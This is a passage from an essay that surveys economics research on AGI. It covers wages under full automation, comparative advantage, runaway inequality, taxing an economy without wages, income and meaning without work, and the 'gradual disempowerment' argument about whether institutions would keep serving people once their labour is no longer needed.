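The collapse is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a person and a unit of capital are equally good at any automated task, so under full automation people earn the same as they would with no machines, which is the minimum that Restrepo's proof allows. Workers in Restrepo's model can do better, because some of them are good at work that takes a machine a lot of compute. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ, they find something similar on the way to full automation: a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, while most people's work loses much of its value.

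### Comparative advantage and the human touch

The usual argument that people will always have work rests on comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade. A country can gain from trading even with a partner that is better at producing everything, because the partner has limited time and does better to spend it where its advantage is greatest. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin apply this to the common claim that people would be to AGI as ants are to people. However capable an AGI is, using it for one task means not using it for another, so it might still gain from trading with people. They suggest that Restrepo's chapter could be read as a formal version of this argument.

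Restrepo agrees that people will keep earning something, but comparative advantage does not determine how much. If the hardware for an AI worker cost $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, and interest and wear came to 30 percent of that each year, using it would cost $4,500 a year. Nobody would pay a person more than that for work the machine could do equally well. Comparative advantage also does not reserve any particular kind of essential work for people. In the textbook example, each country specialises, but when one country is much larger than the other, as the AGI economy would be, it produces both goods and sets the price of each.

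Scarce compute helps workers, because the more valuable each unit is, the more an employer will pay a person to do work that would otherwise use it. Scarce land or minerals can have the opposite effect. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a resource in fixed supply limits growth, and eventually the economy stagnates and wages collapse. Restrepo is less worried, partly because AGI could help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and partly because people own the land. Their average income from work and land together would rise, even without counting income from compute, though people who owned no land would receive none of the land income.

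Demand for human-made services is a better reason to expect wages to keep growing. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only a person can provide, and nearly all of that went to the workers, the labour share would never fall much below a tenth. Wages would also rise as fast as output, since richer customers would pay more for the same hour of work. The argument holds only if people keep refusing to use machines for these services, however good the machines get.

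Restrepo doubts that people would insist on human workers. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI team that knew them perfectly and outperformed the world's best therapists, and whether parents would keep a sick child away from such a team because it lacked the human touch. These examples are persuasive for medicine, where most people care more about results than about who provides them, but less so for football, weddings or friendship.

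Society could also decide to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything. Governments could also slow automation. In the model, this brings workers large gains but reduces output by a growing fraction.

For now, automation may still raise the average wage. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) calculates the labour share at which that wage would be highest, given the amount of capital per worker, and finds that the present share is above that level. Further automation would bring labour's share closer to it. Some wages would fall, and inequality would rise because people own such different amounts of capital.

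### Who would own the machines?

If nearly all income goes to capital, people's incomes depend on how much capital they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation would make inequality grow for generations. Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster with a large following in the AI industry, and the essay brought the subject to readers well outside academic economics.

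Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty, the French economist who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to rise until a large war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor do and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. A rich family could keep buying hammers, but without enough workers to use them, hammers lost value and wages rose. Under full automation, machines would do the workers' part too, so the rich could keep accumulating capital without this shortage of labour driving down their returns.

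Small differences in growth rates then lead to enormous gaps in wealth. If two families start out equally rich, and one's wealth grows by 10 percent a year and the other's by 8 percent, the first will be more than six times as rich as the second after a century. In a note on the essay, Patel wrote that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up "controlling all the galaxies". Patel and Trammell saw no obvious solution, and Patel found it odd that so little thought had gone into finding one.

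In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discussed the consequences further, including why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Cheap labour has helped many poor countries attract investment, but investors would have little use for it if machines cost less.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also expect inequality to rise, but for a simpler reason. People own very different amounts of capital, but each has only one brain to work with. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the American figures that Growiec and colleagues take from Trammell and Patel's essay, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. As income shifts from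 work to capital, its distribution will look more like that of wealth.

Growiec and colleagues assume that capital does not become more concentrated, so in their account inequality rises a great deal and then levels off. In Trammell and Patel's account, it keeps rising because the richest families go on saving more and investing better. Redistributing capital once would largely solve the problem in the first case, but in the second, inequality would return within a few generations.

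Workers also matter to today's economy as savers, because their pensions and bank deposits fund some of its investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when owners' savings alone could fund continued automation. Suppose output is 100, continued automation requires investment of 25, and owners save half of their income while workers save a tenth. If workers receive 60, owners receive 40 and save 20, so 5 of the 6 that workers save is still needed. If workers receive only 50, owners save 25 and can fund the investment alone. Edhan and Hellman call this point "automation breakaway".

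Breakaway can happen even while the economy shrinks. If output fell to 95 but workers received only 40 of it, the owners would save 27.5, more than before. Before breakaway, automation could run short of money if it cut wages too fast and the owners did not save enough of what the workers lost. Edhan and Hellman also find that the remaining jobs might pay well, or even better than before, while total labour income shrinks because so few jobs are left. A survey of people who still had jobs could then be very misleading about how workers as a whole were doing.

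### Taxing an economy without wages

Governments in rich countries raise most of their money from wages, so they could lose revenue just when more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose replacing taxes on work in two stages.

In the first stage, machines do most of the work, but people still own them and spend the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes at this stage. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If it adds 25 percent to all prices, it is equivalent to taking 20 percent of everyone's wages and 20 percent of what they already own. People who live entirely on dividends also pay it, and it doesn't penalise saving. The poor gain if the government returns the money in equal payments to everyone.

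The same reasoning leads them to reject taxing robots, at least at first. A tax on owning robots or computer chips discourages companies from building them, which makes everyone poorer. A tax on the robot cleaning or AI subscriptions that households buy works like any other consumption tax. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument for taxing land also applies to radio spectrum, satellite orbits and other things that nobody can make more of.

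In the second stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, use most of the economy's output for their own purposes. Households don't buy this output, so a consumption tax cannot cover it. Korinek and Lockwood model this stage as a single AI entity that owns all the capital, while people live on what the government takes from it. They compare the AI's capital to a growing tree and ask how much to harvest each year. If people take too much, the capital grows more slowly and later generations get less.

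In the simplest version, the best tax takes a share of the AI's capital each year equal to the rate at which people discount the future, usually about 4 percent. The AI's productivity does not affect this rate. Faster growth makes waiting more worthwhile but also means future people will be rich anyway, and the two effects cancel out. Under another common assumption about people's preferences, the second effect is stronger, and the best tax is about 11 percent if the AI's capital can grow by 20 percent a year.

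Growiec and colleagues take a different view of what to tax while people still own the machines. They expect the physical capital that AI needs, such as chips and robots, to become the scarcest input, and its owners eventually to receive nearly all income. They therefore favour taxing capital to pay for a basic income that rises with capital income, or giving everyone a share of the capital itself, which they call universal basic capital. Korinek and Lockwood also like the idea of shared ownership. The shares would be worth a lot if AI replaced most workers and little if AI disappointed, but in that case people would still have their wages. Shared ownership would therefore come close to providing the insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz said in 2017 was missing.

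Korinek and Lockwood's NBER chapter could not recommend policies. In a more direct version for Brookings, *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. Weinzierl's *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) compares the change to the creation of the welfare state and the introduction of the modern income tax. He notes that governments sometimes made such changes late.

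### Income without work

Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* separates two things people might want from a world without work. One is happiness, which depends on income. Richer people are happier than poorer people in every country, richer countries are happier than poorer ones, and there is no clear income at which the gains stop.

Happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar adds less to a richer person's happiness. If two people earn $20,000 and $200,000, doubling both incomes costs $220,000 and raises their average happiness nearly twice as much as giving all $220,000 to the richer one. The benefits of AGI would therefore depend heavily on how widely people shared the income. They might also take a long time to arrive. Between 1760 and 1840, British output per head rose while workers' wages barely did, so many people finished their working lives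 before the Industrial Revolution made workers better off.

The second thing is meaning, which income does little to provide. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to feel that their lives had an important purpose, largely because they were more religious. Japanese researchers have found that *ikigai*, a person's reason for living, rises only slightly with income and is more closely connected with volunteering and community life.

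Not everyone finds meaning in a job. Lower-paid workers report a greater sense of purpose after they retire. Many women found meaning in family and community life when they had no paid work, though men went through something of an identity crisis when physical strength lost its economic value. Stevenson concludes that people could live well without jobs if they kept their other roles. Keeping those roles would be hard in the United States, where average time spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

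The history is encouraging, but it comes from societies where somebody still had to work. A mother at home or a retired grandparent could be useful to others in ways no machine could match. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, Marinescu thinks AI could either undermine people's *ikigai*, their reason for living, or help them find it.

Economists also disagree about whether governments should pay people to keep working. Korinek and Lockwood cite an argument that governments generally should not, because people can decide for themselves whether work is worth doing. The exception is work with benefits that people overlook, such as daily structure, contact with others or a more stable political system.

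### Would institutions still serve people?

For their second stage, Korinek and Lockwood assume that a government is able to tax an AI entity that owns everything, and willing to spend the revenue on people who own nothing and produce almost nothing. Jan Kulveit and co-authors, who are AI researchers rather than economists, question this kind of assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, choose what to buy and protest, and partly because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff. Even a dictator who cares nothing for the population has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals if the economy depends on healthy, educated workers. AI could remove that reason by taking over the work. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power, as companies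 replace staff to keep up with competitors and governments rely on AI for revenue and defence to keep up with rivals.

The losses would also reinforce one another. People with little income would have less influence over politics, and a government that no longer needed them would have less reason to protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues call the whole process gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent.

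Some evidence supports this argument. Several governments funded by oil revenue give their citizens generous benefits but little say in how the country is run. Norway is also rich in oil and remains a strong democracy, but it was one long before it found the oil. Pensioners are another counterexample, because they have great political influence in many countries without working. However, they live among workers who expect to become pensioners, in states that still depend on those workers. The disagreement is over whether people would keep the rights they won when their labour was needed if the economy stopped needing it.

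Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton's chapter for the NBER is about a more familiar kind of power, the market power of AI suppliers. AI is expensive to develop, and the companies with the most users and data have an advantage, so a few suppliers could dominate the market. Agrawal and colleagues describe the result as a "double harm" for countries that import AI. Workers there lose jobs to it, and everyone then pays monopoly prices for what it produces. More competition between suppliers would reduce this harm, but it would not prevent gradual disempowerment and might speed it up, since a company that keeps its staff out of loyalty is more likely to lose to one that replaces them.

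Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig come closer to Kulveit's concern. Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that central planning fails because the knowledge it requires is scattered among millions of people, such as shopkeepers who know what their neighbours want. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider AI that can extract this local knowledge and process it in one place, which could make central decision-making more efficient than markets. People would then lose one of the things that made them necessary to the economy. Their chapter warns about concentrated power, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that who controls the AI becomes "the central question of political economy".

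Even so, judging by the editors' summaries, none of the sixteen chapters models how politics would change once labour had lost its value. In their comment on Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues briefly warn that the shareholders of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not receive even the wages predicted by Restrepo's model. This is a serious problem for Restrepo's guarantee because it depends on competitive markets, and an owner with enough power could change the rules of those markets or close the zone without AGI.

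Some other economists have started to write about the politics. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI cannot serve human interests if the economy that produces it does not. They warn that AGI could centralise power further and want society to treat AI as a commons. They belong to the post-growth school, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, so few mainstream economists would accept their starting point. Trammell's interview with Forethought covers whether autocracies could grow faster than democracies after AGI.

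*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* opens with Franklin Roosevelt's warning that hungry people without jobs are the stuff of which dictatorships are made. Roosevelt feared what desperate people might do with their political power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would no longer have any. Roosevelt's danger is greatest during the transition, when many people have lost their jobs but the economy still needs other workers, and the loss of political power comes later.

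Economists already have most of the parts for a model of the later danger. The table lists four things that institutions now need from people, along with the research that describes how each need could end.

| What institutions need from people | How the need could end | Where economists model or discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Compute does all the work that growth depends on | Restrepo |
| Savings | Owners can finance further automation themselves | Edhan and Hellman |
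| Taxes on wages | The labour share falls towards zero | Korinek and Lockwood |
| Local knowledge | AI extracts it and processes it centrally | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig |

A political model would add a government or a ruling group that chooses how much to spend on people as these needs disappear. Economists could use it to study whether voting rights are enough to protect people's income and how early a country would have to act.

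Timing could matter a lot for the policies that economists recommend. A basic income that starts after most people have lost their jobs would depend on the goodwill of every later government. Shares distributed while employers and governments still need people would be harder to take away, though their owners would still depend on a government that enforced property rights.
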